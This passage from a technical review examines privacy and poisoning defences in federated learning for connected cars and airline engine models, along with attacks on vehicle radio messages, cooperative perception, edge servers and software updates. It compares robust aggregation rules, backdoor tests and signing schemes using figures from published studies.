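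The server may also compare rounds, and *Images in Motion?* (2025) notes that knowing who took part in each round could help an attacker separate individual updates. In the LOKI attack, which Guo and colleagues describe, a dishonest server sends each client a slightly different model so that their contributions stay distinguishable within the sum. Clients could detect this by comparing checksums of the models they receive. Secure aggregation also makes it harder to inspect updates for sabotage.

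### Limiting the influence of one image

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single record from the result of training, whatever method they use. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results:

P[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) is in S] + δ

P means probability. A small ε means the result would be almost equally likely with or without the record, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. This limits membership inference. If an attacker starts with even odds and δ is zero, the chance of a correct guess is at most e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε), which is 52.5 percent when ε is 0.1, 73 percent when it is 1 and 98 percent when it is 4.

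The usual training method, DP-SGD, has two steps. It first clips the gradient of each image to a maximum length C:

clipped gradient = gradient × min(1, C ÷ length of gradient)

With C at 1.2, a gradient of length 6 shrinks to a fifth of its size. The method then sums the clipped gradients and adds random noise with a standard deviation of σ × C to every number in the sum. The guarantee requires both steps. In Badiya and colleagues' attack, clipping alone left the similarity score at 0.77, while strong noise reduced it to 0.03. The noise also made the trained model less accurate.

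In *SecureDrive-FL* (Gül, Tunuguntla and colleagues, 2026), six simulated clients trained a network to recognise ten driver activities, such as texting, drinking and driving safely, from images of the driver. DP-SGD lowered accuracy from 93.8 to 80.0 percent and increased training time from about 6 minutes to nearly two and a half hours.

The formal protection was still very weak. The researchers set ε to 4 for a single round, but over 120 rounds it grew to about 49. At that value, e^ε is about 2 × 10²¹, so the formula allows an attacker to be practically certain whether an image was in the training data. The noise may still defeat existing attacks, but this is no longer mathematically guaranteed. The formula also covers only one image at a time, so it gives even less protection to a driver who appears in many.

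### Whether noise harms rare classes most

The noise is likely to hinder learning of rare cases more than common ones. With Gül and colleagues' settings, the noise in any one direction has a standard deviation of about 1.45. In a batch of 32 images, 31 that call for the same change can together contribute up to 37.2, far more than the noise, but a single image of something rare can contribute at most 1.2. Repeated rounds average out some of the noise, but the model needs many more of them to learn the rare case. Clipping makes this worse because unfamiliar images tend to produce large errors and long gradients, which clipping shortens the most.

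Adjusting the settings cannot fully solve this, because differential privacy deliberately stops a model from depending much on any one record. If a fleet has only a handful of images of wheelchair users at night, the model can learn from them only by depending heavily on each one. Gül and colleagues do not report accuracy for each activity, so their results cannot show how large the effect is.

### Encryption and trusted hardware

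Homomorphic encryption lets a server add clients' updates together without decrypting them. In Gül and colleagues' tests, encrypting every parameter did not reduce accuracy, but training took 3.3 times as long and used nearly three times as much memory. Encrypting only the largest values saved no time, because picking them out took as long as the encryption it avoided. The clients hold the decryption keys, so a client that cooperated with the server could expose the others' updates.

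Trusted hardware protects data while a computer is using it. The processor sets aside an area of memory, called an enclave, that even the machine's operator cannot read, and it can prove to a client which program is running there. In the master's thesis *Mixed Confidential Federated Learning as a Service for Vehicles*, Araujo Thomaz (2026) uses enclaves on edge servers to train models for cars whose own computers are too weak to do so. Enclaves slow computing and data transfer, so only the critical parts of the program run inside them.

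This arrangement requires the weaker cars to upload their data, which federated learning is mainly meant to avoid. Their owners rely on the chip's security to protect that data, and the saving in uploads disappears.

### Who gains compared with uploading video

Raw video reveals faces, number plates and the car's position. According to *Privacy-Aware Sharing of Raw Spatial Sensor Data for Cooperative Perception* (2025), a receiving car can easily estimate a camera's position and direction from the images alone. An update from a detector trained on hundreds of street images reveals far less, and present evidence suggests that an honest server would rarely recover a recognisable picture from it.

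Passers-by probably gain the most from federated training. They never agreed to be filmed, and a face that fills only a few pixels of a street scene would be lost in even a fairly good reconstruction. Split inference protects them much less if the car sends features from the network's early layers, because the server may be able to reconstruct the scene ten times a second.

Passengers have more reason to worry about cameras inside the car, because the same few people appear in many images and their faces fill much of the picture. A cabin model should therefore be trained with secure aggregation and many clients in each round, and with added noise if the model still works well enough. Passengers must also trust the manufacturer's software, as they would if it uploaded video.

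A manufacturer gains mainly by storing fewer recordings that could leak, but it cannot assume that updates fall outside privacy law. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish project in which two healthcare providers trained a shared model to predict hospital readmissions. The national privacy regulator concluded in 2023 that the model's parameters might contain sensitive information that an attacker could recover, and the project was not extended. Swedish policy has since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that someone assesses each system's risks.

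Airlines mostly want to protect commercial secrets, such as how hard they work their engines. The experiments on images provide little evidence about whether model updates would reveal these secrets. Engine records contain far fewer numbers than a photograph, which generally makes inversion easier, and an airline with data from only one engine has little other data to mix it with. Secure aggregation among six airlines would add little overhead, but five of them could still combine their updates to work out the sixth airline's update. Secure aggregation would also rule out the methods that Landau and colleagues tested against noisy data, because those methods send every airline's model to all its competitors.

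## Poisoned updates and the defences against them

A federated server adds its clients' updates to the shared model without seeing the data behind them. If one car sends a harmful update, every car that downloads the next version receives some of the damage. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) distinguishes data poisoning, in which the attacker alters a client's training data and lets the client train on it as usual, from model poisoning, in which the attacker writes the update directly.

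### What central collection already allows

Central training is also vulnerable to data poisoning. Someone who controls a car could upload altered recordings, a dishonest labeller could mark red lights as green, and a vandal could deface a road sign that thousands of uncompromised cars then film. Ben Chaabene (2026) notes in *Robust Federated Learning Frameworks Against Data Flipping Threats in Autonomous Vehicles* that label flipping, which swaps one label for another, is a well-known threat to centrally trained models.

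Poisoned images are easier to deal with when a company holds the recordings, because its engineers can inspect them, which they cannot do on a federated server. They can correct the label on a suspicious image, trace the image to the car that sent it, delete everything else from that car and retrain. Some poisoned images would still get through, because nobody can watch every recording.

Model poisoning has no real equivalent in central training, because the company's own computers calculate the gradients. A federated client can send any numbers as its update. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) explains that writing the update directly gives an attacker much more freedom than mislabelling images, because mislabelled images can only produce updates that could come from training on images.

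### Faults, sabotage and backdoors

Some harmful updates are accidental. A misaligned camera on a car or a faulty temperature sensor at an airline can corrupt updates, as in the noise experiments by Landau and colleagues. Researchers call a client "Byzantine" if it may send arbitrary updates, whether through a fault or malice, and a filter that examines only the updates cannot distinguish the two causes.

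In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to lower the model's overall accuracy. If accuracy fell by 20 percentage points, any test would show it, and the operator could restore the previous version. A loss of two or three points is harder to notice, because the operator does not know how accurate the model would have been without the attack.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour set off by a chosen trigger in the input. For example, a network that recognises traffic lights might report a red light as green whenever a certain mark appears beside it. Ordinary test images do not contain the mark, so a good test score is no evidence that the backdoor is absent.

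### Averages that resist outliers

Suppose five cars send updates for a single parameter. Four honest cars send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and the fifth sends 50. The average is 10.8, more than ten times what it would be without the fifth car. The table shows how the main defences handle the same five numbers.

| Rule | What the server does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | Adds the updates and divides by five | 10.8 |
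| Median | Takes the middle value | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest | 1.03 |
| Krum | Keeps the one update that is closest to its neighbours | 1.0 |
| Norm clipping, with a limit of 1.5 | Shortens long updates to the limit, then averages | 1.1 |
| Trusted reference data, which give 1.0 | Weights updates by how well their direction matches the reference, and scales them to its size | 1.0 |

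A real update has millions of numbers. The median and the trimmed mean treat each parameter separately, so the result can combine values from many different cars. Krum compares whole updates and gives each client a score:

score of client k = Σ (distance between the updates of k and j)²

The sum covers only client k's n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of clients and f is the assumed number of attackers. With five clients and one assumed attacker, it covers two neighbours. An update of 1.0 scores 0.01 and the update of 50 scores about 4,792. Krum selects the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several low-scoring updates instead.

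Norm clipping applies the clipping step of DP-SGD to a client's whole update instead of the gradient of one image. The norm is the update's length.

In the reference method, FLTrust, the server calculates its own update from a small set of trusted data. It ignores client updates that point the opposite way and gives more weight to those that point the same way.

All of these rules work only up to a certain number of attackers. If three of the five cars had sent 50, the median would have been 50. Krum's mathematical guarantee requires at least 2f + 3 clients for f attackers, or five clients for one attacker and seven for two. FLTrust does not need an honest majority, but it depends on the quality of the reference data.

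### Attacks that stay within the honest range

An attacker who knows the rule can send a less conspicuous value than 50. If the fifth car sends 0.9, the trimmed mean falls from 1.0 to 0.97. A filter cannot distinguish this value from an honest one, because an honest car also sent 0.9. One such change has little effect, but the attacker can make small changes to millions of parameters in every round. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) warns that these changes can add up until training fails, even with a robust rule like the median. Clients can counter this by averaging their own gradients over several rounds. This reduces the random differences between honest clients, so a malicious update has to be closer to the honest ones to escape detection.

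Norm clipping has a similar weakness, since an attacker can keep each update just under the limit. *Armadillo* (2025) still recommends it as a first defence because it takes little computation and stops many simple attacks. It cites a test in which a limit at the 90th percentile of honest updates almost stopped attackers who had enlarged their updates. Such a limit also shrinks the largest tenth of honest updates, which are likely to come from clients with unusual data.

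### When an honest car looks like an attacker

Suppose the fifth car is honest and sends 3.0 because it drives in a snowy region and the model has not yet learned to handle snow. Plain averaging gives 1.4. Every other rule in the table gives the same result as it did for the attacker's 50, so under those rules the honest car has no more influence than the attacker.

In a larger fleet, the median can completely remove the influence of rare data. If 98 cars send 1.0 and two cars driving in snow send 3.0, the average is 1.04, which is slightly closer to the snow value. The median is 1.0, and it would stay there in every round until about half the cars were driving in snow.

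Most robust rules assume that honest clients have similar data. *ProDiGy* (2025) points out that very uneven data can resemble an attack, and *LEAN* (2026) avoids the problem by assuming that every client is honest. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the rules on everyday photographs, divided unevenly among 1,000 clients, with no attackers. Plain averaging, norm clipping and the trimmed mean all reached 86.6 percent accuracy, while the median reached 84.2 percent and Krum only 46.9. Simple rules can therefore lose little accuracy on average, but the average does not show how accuracy changed for clients with rare data.

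Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *FUSE*, using a form of federated learning that deliberately enlarges the updates of clients for which the model works badly. A filter that rejects long updates removed 22 to 36 percent of the updates from the 20 percent of honest clients with the largest errors, and up to 92 percent under the worst attack. It caught only 61 to 69 percent of the malicious updates. The enlargement makes these clients' updates stand out more than they would in plain averaging, so the figures probably overstate the problem for an ordinary fleet.

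Their own filter uses a small reference set of 20 labelled examples per class. It removed less than 10 percent of the updates from struggling honest clients and at least 85 percent of the malicious ones. But under one subtle attack on a text classifier, it removed none of the malicious updates and 68 percent of those from struggling clients.

The server also has to guess how many attackers there are. When Sun and colleagues kept the filter set for four attackers but reduced the real number to none, the filter rejected honest clients instead. In the worst case, honest clients kept 61 percent of their influence, down from 84 percent.

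Averaging updates in small groups before applying a robust rule makes honest clients' updates more alike. According to *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026), this takes more computing and can reduce the share of attackers that the rule tolerates. Averaging also spreads a bad update to the others in its group.

Trusted reference data can protect the snowy car only if they include snow. A carmaker could collect images of snow, but if it already has plenty, it has less need for that car's update. The method works best if a few vetted examples are enough to recognise a useful update and the fleet supplies the variety.

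### Fourteen rules tested on traffic lights

*An Empirical Analysis of Secure Federated Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Applications* (Mia and Amini, 2025) tested 14 aggregation rules for driving. Twenty simulated cars, five of them malicious, trained a small network for 200 rounds on LISA traffic-light images, and the data differed from car to car. The study calls these rules "secure aggregation", but most are robust rules of the kind described above and do not hide the updates.

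The table gives the accuracy of six of the rules without an attack and under the worst of seven poisoning attacks.

| Rule | No attack | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 99.7% | 51.3% |
| Median | 99.2% | 98.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 99.5% | 98.3% |
| Krum | 98.4% | 84.3% |
| FLTrust | 98.6% | 98.2% |
| CONTRA, which rates clients by reputation | 51.2% | 0.0% |

Plain averaging lost less than 0.2 percentage points under five of the seven attacks and failed badly only when attackers enlarged their updates. Krum did worst against an attack designed for it, and that attack did no harm to plain averaging. An attacker who knows which rule a server uses therefore has an advantage.

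CONTRA failed even without an attack. A score of 51.2 percent recurs among the failed runs, which suggests that those models gave the same answer for nearly every image. Different settings might have prevented some of these failures. The task also seems too easy to distinguish between the better rules, since most of them scored above 98 percent.

The attack that defeated plain averaging was also meant to plant a backdoor. Mia and Amini report only overall accuracy, so their results do not show whether the trigger worked in the models that scored 98 or 99 percent.

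### A backdoor in an engine model

Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*. Four simulated airlines, each with 50 engines from a NASA simulation, trained a small network to predict how many flights an engine had left and whether it was close to failure. Two airlines had engines with one type of fault, and the other two had engines with two types.

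In the main attack, one airline taught the model to treat an abnormal temperature reading as a sign of health. This backdoor counted as successful if the model classified an engine near failure as healthy when that reading appeared. In a separate attack, two airlines sent greatly enlarged updates in the wrong direction. The table gives averages over five runs, with errors measured in flights.

| Rule | Error, no attack | Error with the backdoor | Backdoor success | Error with two saboteurs |
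|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 16.6 | 16.9 | 94.9% | 84.0 |
| Median or trimmed mean | 16.7 | 17.4 | 49.8% | 84.0 |
| Krum | 18.7 | 19.6 | 6.4% | 24.0 |

With plain averaging, the backdoor worked almost every time, but the error on ordinary data rose by only 0.3 flights, less than the normal variation between runs. An airline that checked only that error would have put the model into service.

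The median and the trimmed mean are identical with four clients, because both average the two middle values. Krum was the only rule that resisted both attacks, but it uses only one of the four airlines' updates in each round. Without an attack, its error was 18.7 flights, slightly worse than the average of 17.9 when each airline trained alone. The difference is within the variation between runs, but it suggests that using Krum can cancel out the benefit of training together.

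Krum was also unreliable. With a single attacker, its error was about 19 flights in four runs and 41 in the fifth, where it seems to have selected an honest airline's model that fitted the other airlines' engines badly. Krum's guarantee requires at least five clients to cover a single attacker, and this test had four.

Mitra and colleagues repeated the tests with six airlines, still with one attacker in the backdoor test. The backdoor then succeeded 45.8 percent of the time with plain averaging and 3.4 percent with Krum, presumably because the attacker had a smaller share of the average. With four airlines and more varied flight conditions, the backdoor succeeded 99.9 percent of the time with plain averaging, 92.6 percent with the median and 16.1 percent with Krum.

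Personalised models did not prevent the attack. When each airline kept its own final layers, as in FedRep, the backdoor worked on the honest airlines 63 percent of the time on average, and between 14 and 100 percent in individual runs. The attack had corrupted the shared layers, which every airline's final layers depend on. Using Krum for the shared layers cut the success rate to 2.8 percent but added about 1.8 flights to the error of the personalised models.

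The attacker in these tests did not adapt to the defence. Mitra and colleagues cite an attack by Foroughi and colleagues that changes only a few important layers. Its success rate reached 97 percent, and it got past both Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean. Mitra and colleagues recommend testing models on data that contain triggers, but the tester has to guess the trigger.

### Flipped labels in toy cars

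Ben Chaabene used three small physical toy cars with cameras to train a network to recognise traffic signs and lights, with a Jetson computer as the server. One car swapped the labels of one class, for example by marking red lights as green. Overall accuracy fell from 93.7 to 73.9 percent when that car was available for 90 percent of rounds, and to 82.3 percent when it was available for 70 percent.

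The thesis proposes a three-stage defence called FALCON. Each car checks its own update for anomalies, other cars test suspicious updates on clean labelled data, and the server looks for clients whose updates stay unusual over many rounds. With the malicious car available for 90 percent of rounds, FALCON restored accuracy to 92.1 percent. In a separate simulation with 50 clients, ten of them malicious, it cut the success rate of the label swaps from 94.3 to 3.3 percent and wrongly flagged 1.8 percent of honest clients.

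The thesis reports some of these results inconsistently. It gives the loss in recognising the attacked class as about 17 percentage points in one place and more than 25 in another, and FALCON's extra time per round as about 15 milliseconds in one table and 2.4 seconds in another. An attacker who controls a car's software could also turn off the first check. The second stage needs clean data in every car and lets cars examine each other's updates, which reduces the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide.

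### How many attackers a fleet might have

| Study | Malicious clients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mia and Amini | 5 of 20 | 25% |
| Mitra and colleagues | 1 or 2 of 4, 1 or 2 of 6 | 17% to 50% |
| Ben Chaabene, toy cars | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| Ben Chaabene, simulation | 10 of 50 | 20% |

To control a quarter of a fleet of 100,000 cars, an attacker would have to compromise 25,000 of them. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that such shares are unrealistic for large systems, because the attacker has to break into the devices, keep control of them and avoid detection. For systems with thousands of clients or more, they consider at most 0.1 percent realistic for data poisoning and 0.01 percent for model poisoning, or 100 and 10 cars in this fleet. If each round used 1,000 cars chosen at random, one of those 10 would take part in about one round in ten.

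At those shares, plain averaging lost 1.5 percentage points of accuracy on everyday photographs under data poisoning and 3.7 under model poisoning. On handwritten characters, it lost 2 and 10 points respectively. The researchers call plain averaging highly robust, but 10 points is a large loss when only one client in 10,000 is malicious. With simple defences such as norm clipping, accuracy fell by less than a point in most tests, even when 1 percent of clients were malicious.

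Authenticated hardware makes large attacks harder still. A chip in each car can hold a secret key and prove to the server that an update comes from a genuine car running approved software. This keeps out fake clients, the cheapest kind of malicious client. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) assumes that a fake client costs $1 and a compromised device $100. In its simulation of about 3,400 clients with norm clipping, 179 fake clients lowered accuracy by 1.4 points at a cost of $179, while 170 compromised devices lowered it by 3.0 points at a cost of $17,000.

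The chip cannot verify that the data are accurate. If a car films a defaced sign or its owner tampers with a camera, the approved software will still produce a correctly signed update from bad data. Cars of the same model also run the same software, so a single flaw could let an attacker take over a large part of the fleet at once. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) identifies such a takeover as the main remaining risk for filters that need an honest majority. For a fleet with authenticated hardware, assuming that 20 to 33 percent of the cars are compromised is therefore a reasonable model of a fleet-wide break-in but a poor model of ordinary sabotage.

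The dishonest share can be much higher among airlines, because one dishonest member in a group of four is already 25 percent. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider attacks in such small groups unlikely, since contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. They also found data poisoning completely ineffective there, but they tested only untargeted attacks. Mitra and colleagues planted their backdoor by altering one airline's training data. These studies also don't show that a large car fleet is safe from backdoors at the low shares Shejwalkar and colleagues expect, because none of them tested a backdoor at 0.01 percent.

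### Filtering updates that the server cannot see

Most of these defences need to compare individual updates, but secure aggregation shows the server only their sum. In the example with five cars, the server would receive a total of 54, from which it could detect a problem but not identify the car that had sent 50. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) states that secure aggregation protects confidentiality but does nothing to stop a harmful update.

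One compromise uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a client prove a fact about its update without revealing the update. A car could prove that its update is no longer than the clipping limit. *ByzSFL* (2025) uses such proofs to combine filtering with encrypted updates. The proofs add computing work for each client, and a proof of length doesn't show whether the update is malicious. The airline with the backdoor trained normally on altered data, so its update was an ordinary size and would probably have passed.

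The servers can also run the whole filter on encrypted or divided updates. Mia and Amini did this with FLTrust, using several servers that calculate together without seeing the updates. For a small traffic-light network and 20 cars, 50 rounds took 13.99 hours, compared with 4.05 hours for plain averaging under the same protection, and needed about 14 times as many communications.

*Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) combines hidden updates with Krum and with mixing for uneven data. The data each client exchanges grows roughly with the square of the number of clients. With 100 clients, 20 of which pool what they learn to spy on the others, the method can tolerate at most 29 that send harmful updates. It might suit a few airlines, but a round with 1,000 cars would require far too much data exchange.

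A less resource-intensive option is to apply secure aggregation to small groups and compare the group sums. With 1,000 cars in groups of ten, the server would receive 100 sums and could discard any that looked wrong. Discarding a group because of one bad update would also remove nine honest ones, and each car's update would be hidden among ten instead of 1,000. An unusual update from a single car driving in snow would stand out less in a group sum, but if the server did reject that group, nobody could tell whether the cause was the snow or a poisoned update.

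## Attacks on messages, edge servers and software updates

A poisoned update does no harm until cars start driving with the new model, but an attack on a running system can affect a car within a fraction of a second. The simplest such attack is to block the car's radio.

### Jamming and forced delay

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that a car or base station uses to receive messages. Encryption does not help, because the receiver cannot pick out the message. The immediate effect is the same as an accidental loss of connection, but an attacker can choose a busy junction at rush hour and keep the jammer running. Failure rates measured in ordinary driving are therefore a poor predictor of how often a link will fail under attack.

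*Human Driver Temperament and the Safety Impact* (2026) reviews attacks on C-V2X, a radio standard vehicles use to exchange messages with each other and roadside equipment. One earlier attack cut the share of packets reaching its target by 90 percent. In dense traffic, a crude attack worked nearly as well as a sophisticated one because the channel was already crowded. In the paper's own scenario, a flood of messages reduced delivery of traffic-light timings to about 20 percent when many vehicles used the system.

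A car that does its own driving can cope with losing most of these messages. Suppose a traffic light sends its timing ten times a second and each message has a 20 percent chance of arriving. The car receives one every half second on average, and about 11 percent of one-second periods bring none. The timing rarely changes that quickly, and the car's cameras can usually detect the light.

Split inference is much less tolerant of lost packets. In the Luxembourg system, the features for one frame would fill about 88 packets of 1,500 bytes. If a jammer destroys 1 percent of packets at random, only 41 percent of frames arrive complete, and if it destroys 10 percent, about one frame in 10,000 does. The system does not resend lost packets, and its compression method generally cannot recover the data that follow a gap. Adding spare packets for error correction would help against light jamming but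 make the upload larger.

An attacker can also delay messages without destroying them. In *Mitigating Degradation Attacks in Cooperative Autonomous Driving via Intention Sharing* (2026), the attacker floods a roadside unit with data about vehicles that do not exist. Processing this data takes up the unit's time, so genuine messages arrive later and less regularly, though not necessarily in smaller numbers. This can increase errors in the gaps between cars and raise the risk of a collision. A car that checks only for missing packets would not detect the delay, so it also has to check how old each message is.

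*Analyzing the Impact of Adversarial Attacks on C-V2X-Enabled Road Safety* (2026) uses a measure that captures both loss and delay:

age of information = current time − time at which the sender created the newest message received

The paper simulates a three-lane motorway on which cars send messages every 100 milliseconds and attackers deny them 50 to 90 percent of the radio resources. At the simulation's average speed of 70 kilometres per hour, a car moves 19 metres for every second that passes without a new position report.

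Some attacks slow the receiving computer instead of the network. *CP-FREEZER* (2025) describes the first attack that uses messages between vehicles to delay the receiver's perception. One known way to slow a detector is to make it propose thousands of false objects, each marked by a box. Many detectors compare overlapping boxes in pairs to remove duplicates. There are 4,950 possible pairs among 100 boxes and about 50 million among 10,000. A car can limit the number of boxes it processes and drop the shared data if processing takes too long.

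The damage from jamming also depends on how the car responds. *Human Driver Temperament and the Safety Impact* compares two responses for cars that use radio messages to follow each other closely. They can return to ordinary cruise control, which relies on their own sensors, or make a controlled stop. Under ordinary cruise control they lose string stability, so a small change of speed at the front of a line grows as it passes back. If every car stops when it loses its link, as Baidu's cars reportedly did in Wuhan, one cheap transmitter can block a road.

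### Signed messages with false content

In cooperative perception, vehicles and roadside units share what they sense, so a car can learn about a pedestrian hidden behind a van. They may share raw lidar scans, features or lists of detected objects. The receiving car combines this with its own data before it plans a path.

Vehicles normally sign their messages. A digital signature proves that the holder of a particular secret key sent the message and that nobody has changed it since. But someone who controls a participating car can alter the data before the car signs it, so a message with a genuine signature can still contain false data.

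*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) tested false-data attacks in simulated traffic scenes with three to five connected cars, one of them malicious. The attacker tried to add a false object, or hide a real one, within 30 metres of the victim. Lidar produces a new scan every 100 milliseconds, which leaves little time to compute a convincing fake, so the attacker prepared each fake from the previous scan and shifted it to match the new one.

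The researchers also tested a defence. Each car shares a map that marks areas as free, occupied or unknown, and the receiver looks for conflicts:

conflict = area that one car marks as occupied ∩ area that another marks as free

A second check compares the combined map with the detected objects. A car detected where the map shows empty road is suspicious, and so is an occupied area with no detected object.

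| Data shared | Attacker's aim | Attack success | True-positive rate of the check | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar scans | Add an object | 86.0% | 80.9% | 2.0% |
| Lidar scans | Hide an object | 87.3% | 38.0% | 5.6% |
| Features | Add an object | 90.0% | 80.1% | 2.0% |
| Features | Hide an object | 99.3% | 42.5% | 2.2% |
| Lists of objects | Add an object | 98.7% | 84.8% | 2.7% |
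| Lists of objects | Hide an object | 0.3% | Not reported | Not reported |

Leaving an object off a list almost never worked, presumably because other cars still reported it. The paper's summary gives a detection rate of 91.5 percent and a false-positive rate below 3 percent, but every detection rate in this breakdown is lower, and one false-positive rate is higher. The check was worst at finding hidden objects, which are usually more dangerous than invented ones. If the 2 percent false-positive rate applies to every scan, a car would get a false alarm about every five seconds, so it could not brake for each one. It could instead ignore the shared data about the disputed area.

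Zhang and colleagues also recorded eight scenarios with three real cars at MCity, a test site built like a small town. They report that the attacks ran in real time and led to hard braking and collisions when tested with Baidu's Apollo driving software.

The check works only if at least one honest car can see the disputed area. *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (2026) calls the underlying problem "verification asymmetry". Shared data are most useful in areas the receiver cannot see, where it has nothing to compare them with.

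### Smaller lies and faster attacks

Newer attacks can also deceive a car about objects in plain view. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) shifted the positions of real cars in the shared data by no more than half a metre. The 2023 check ignores conflicts smaller than about 2.7 square metres, to allow for ordinary errors. Moving a 4-metre car half a metre sideways leaves a conflict of only about 2 square metres.

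Such a small error becomes dangerous when the software uses it to predict movement. Suppose the attacker shifts the apparent position of a car in the next lane by another 10 centimetres in each of five frames. At ten frames a second, the car seems to be moving sideways at 1 metre per second. If the victim's software extends that movement over the next three seconds, it predicts a shift of 3 metres, almost a full lane.

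In simulated driving, attacks that made a car appear closer to the victim's lane caused unnecessary braking in 75 percent of scenarios. Attacks that made an approaching car appear farther away raised the risk of collision in 40 percent. Existing defences detected fewer than 13 percent of the attacks. Some compare whole feature maps, which have about 140,000 positions, while the attack changes only about 50. A new defence that examines the features around each safety-critical object detected 58 to 84 percent of attacks, with a false-positive rate of 5 percent.

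These attackers knew the parameters of the perception model, which is realistic if every car runs the same one. But in *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks* (2026), a single malicious participant misled even cars whose models differed from its own. Each attack took about 2 milliseconds on an embedded Jetson computer, so computing time is no longer much of an obstacle.

Defenders can also look for a group of honest participants. The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) describes ROBOSAC, a method that picks random groups of other cars and compares each group's result with what the car perceives alone. If one of five other cars is malicious, a random group of three has a 40 percent chance of excluding it. Ten tries would include an honest group more than 99 percent of the time, but each try takes computing time, and the comparison still depends on the car's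 own view.

The filtering defence in *SafeCoop* (2025) brought performance under attack closer to normal, but journeys took longer, probably because the cars drove more cautiously. A car that can drive alone is safest if it uses shared data only as a reason for extra care. For example, it can slow down after a report of a hidden pedestrian, but it should not speed up because of a report of an empty road.

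### What a compromised edge server could do

A malicious car can mislead only the cars that use its data, but an edge server that performs split inference returns results to every car it serves. An intruder on that server could delete a cyclist from one car's list of objects, add a false obstacle to another's and delay the results for a third. The intruder could also copy the features the cars send and try to reconstruct what their cameras saw.

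With ten automated cars per cell, as in the New York calculation, an edge server covering 100 cells would serve about 1,000 cars at once, and a cloud service for the whole city would serve about 99,000. Edge servers therefore limit how many cars one break-in can affect, but the operator has to protect many more sites, some of them in roadside cabinets.

Servers face threats familiar from other industries. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), which covers cybersecurity for road vehicles, lists staff who abuse their access, break-ins over the internet, physical access with a USB stick, and attacks that stop a server from providing services that vehicles rely on.

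Authentication lets the car confirm that it is talking to the right server, but it does not detect an attacker who has taken over that server. Attestation adds evidence about the server's software. When the server starts, a security chip records a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of each program. The car sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the hashes so that an attacker cannot reuse an old reply. The car, or a service run by its manufacturer, then compares the hashes with an approved list.

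Attestation can miss an attacker who exploits a flaw in an approved program after it has started, because the recorded hashes do not change. Zhang and colleagues (2023) also warn that trusted hardware is difficult to deploy and that attackers can extract information from it through side channels, such as small differences in timing.

The last safeguard is the on-board plausibility check, which compares each remote answer with the car's own sensor data and with physical limits. With this check, many attacks can cause only unnecessary braking, though that still endangers following traffic.

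This check is weakest where remote inference is most useful. A car sends features to a large remote network because its own network might miss something, such as a cyclist half hidden by a van. If the server deletes that cyclist, the on-board check may miss the deletion for the same reason. To guard against this, the car would have to drive as if it had only its own sensors and software, which would give up much of the benefit of splitting.

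### Physical access to the car

On-board inference avoids these servers, but a car parked on the street is harder to guard than a data centre, and owners, mechanics, renters and thieves can all reach its computer. UNECE's list of possible routes of attack includes USB and diagnostic ports, debugging connections left over from development, replaced sensors and extra hardware fitted between two components.

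Physical tampering usually affects one car at a time, but it threatens the fleet if the attacker can extract something that works elsewhere. For example, if all cars held the same secret key, an attacker who stole it from one could impersonate any of them. Each car should therefore have its own key, stored in a chip designed to keep it from being read.

The computer also holds a copy of the model. An attacker can buy one car, extract the model's parameters and study them for weaknesses to use against the rest of the fleet. Both studies of fabricated data assume that the attacker has done something like this. In split inference, the later layers stay on the server, so the attacker has less to study, though attacks that transfer between models reduce this protection.

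Fewer people can reach an airliner's computers, but the risk is similar. According to PolicyRisk's *FAA Orders Airplane Wi-Fi Locks to Foil Sky-High Hackers* (2026), the FAA has given American owners of certain Bombardier business jets six months from 4 March 2026 to fit locks on network ports.

### Signing a new model

A false software release could affect more cars than any of these attacks, because every car that installed it would run the attacker's model. If a manufacturer signed all its releases with a single key, anyone who stole it could take over the fleet. Uptane, an open standard for vehicle software updates, divides the signing among four roles with separate keys.

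| Role | What it signs | What it helps the car detect |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys for all four roles | A signature made with a withdrawn key |
| Targets | The size and hash of each file | An altered file |
| Snapshot | Which files the repository released at the same time | A mixture of old and new files |
| Timestamp | Whether anything new is available | An old record presented as current |

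Uptane uses this division so that the theft of one key need not compromise the whole system. The standard also uses two repositories, each with its own four roles. The image repository describes the manufacturer's genuine files, and the director repository specifies which of them a particular car should install.

Suppose the manufacturer releases version 42 of a detection model. The car carries out these steps:

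1. It obtains the current time from a trusted source, so that it can recognise expired records.
2. It checks the director's root, timestamp, snapshot and targets records, in that order, and learns that it should install version 42.
3. It checks the same four records from the image repository and rejects any attempt to go back to an older release.
4. It confirms that both repositories give the same description of version 42.
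5. It downloads the file, calculates the hash and installs the model only if the hash matches.

Changing a single parameter in the file would change the hash. The director needs its keys online because it gives each car individual instructions, but the manufacturer can keep the most important image-repository keys offline. An intruder who stole only the director's keys could tell a car to install a genuine but wrong file, such as a model made for a different camera, but could not add a model of their own.

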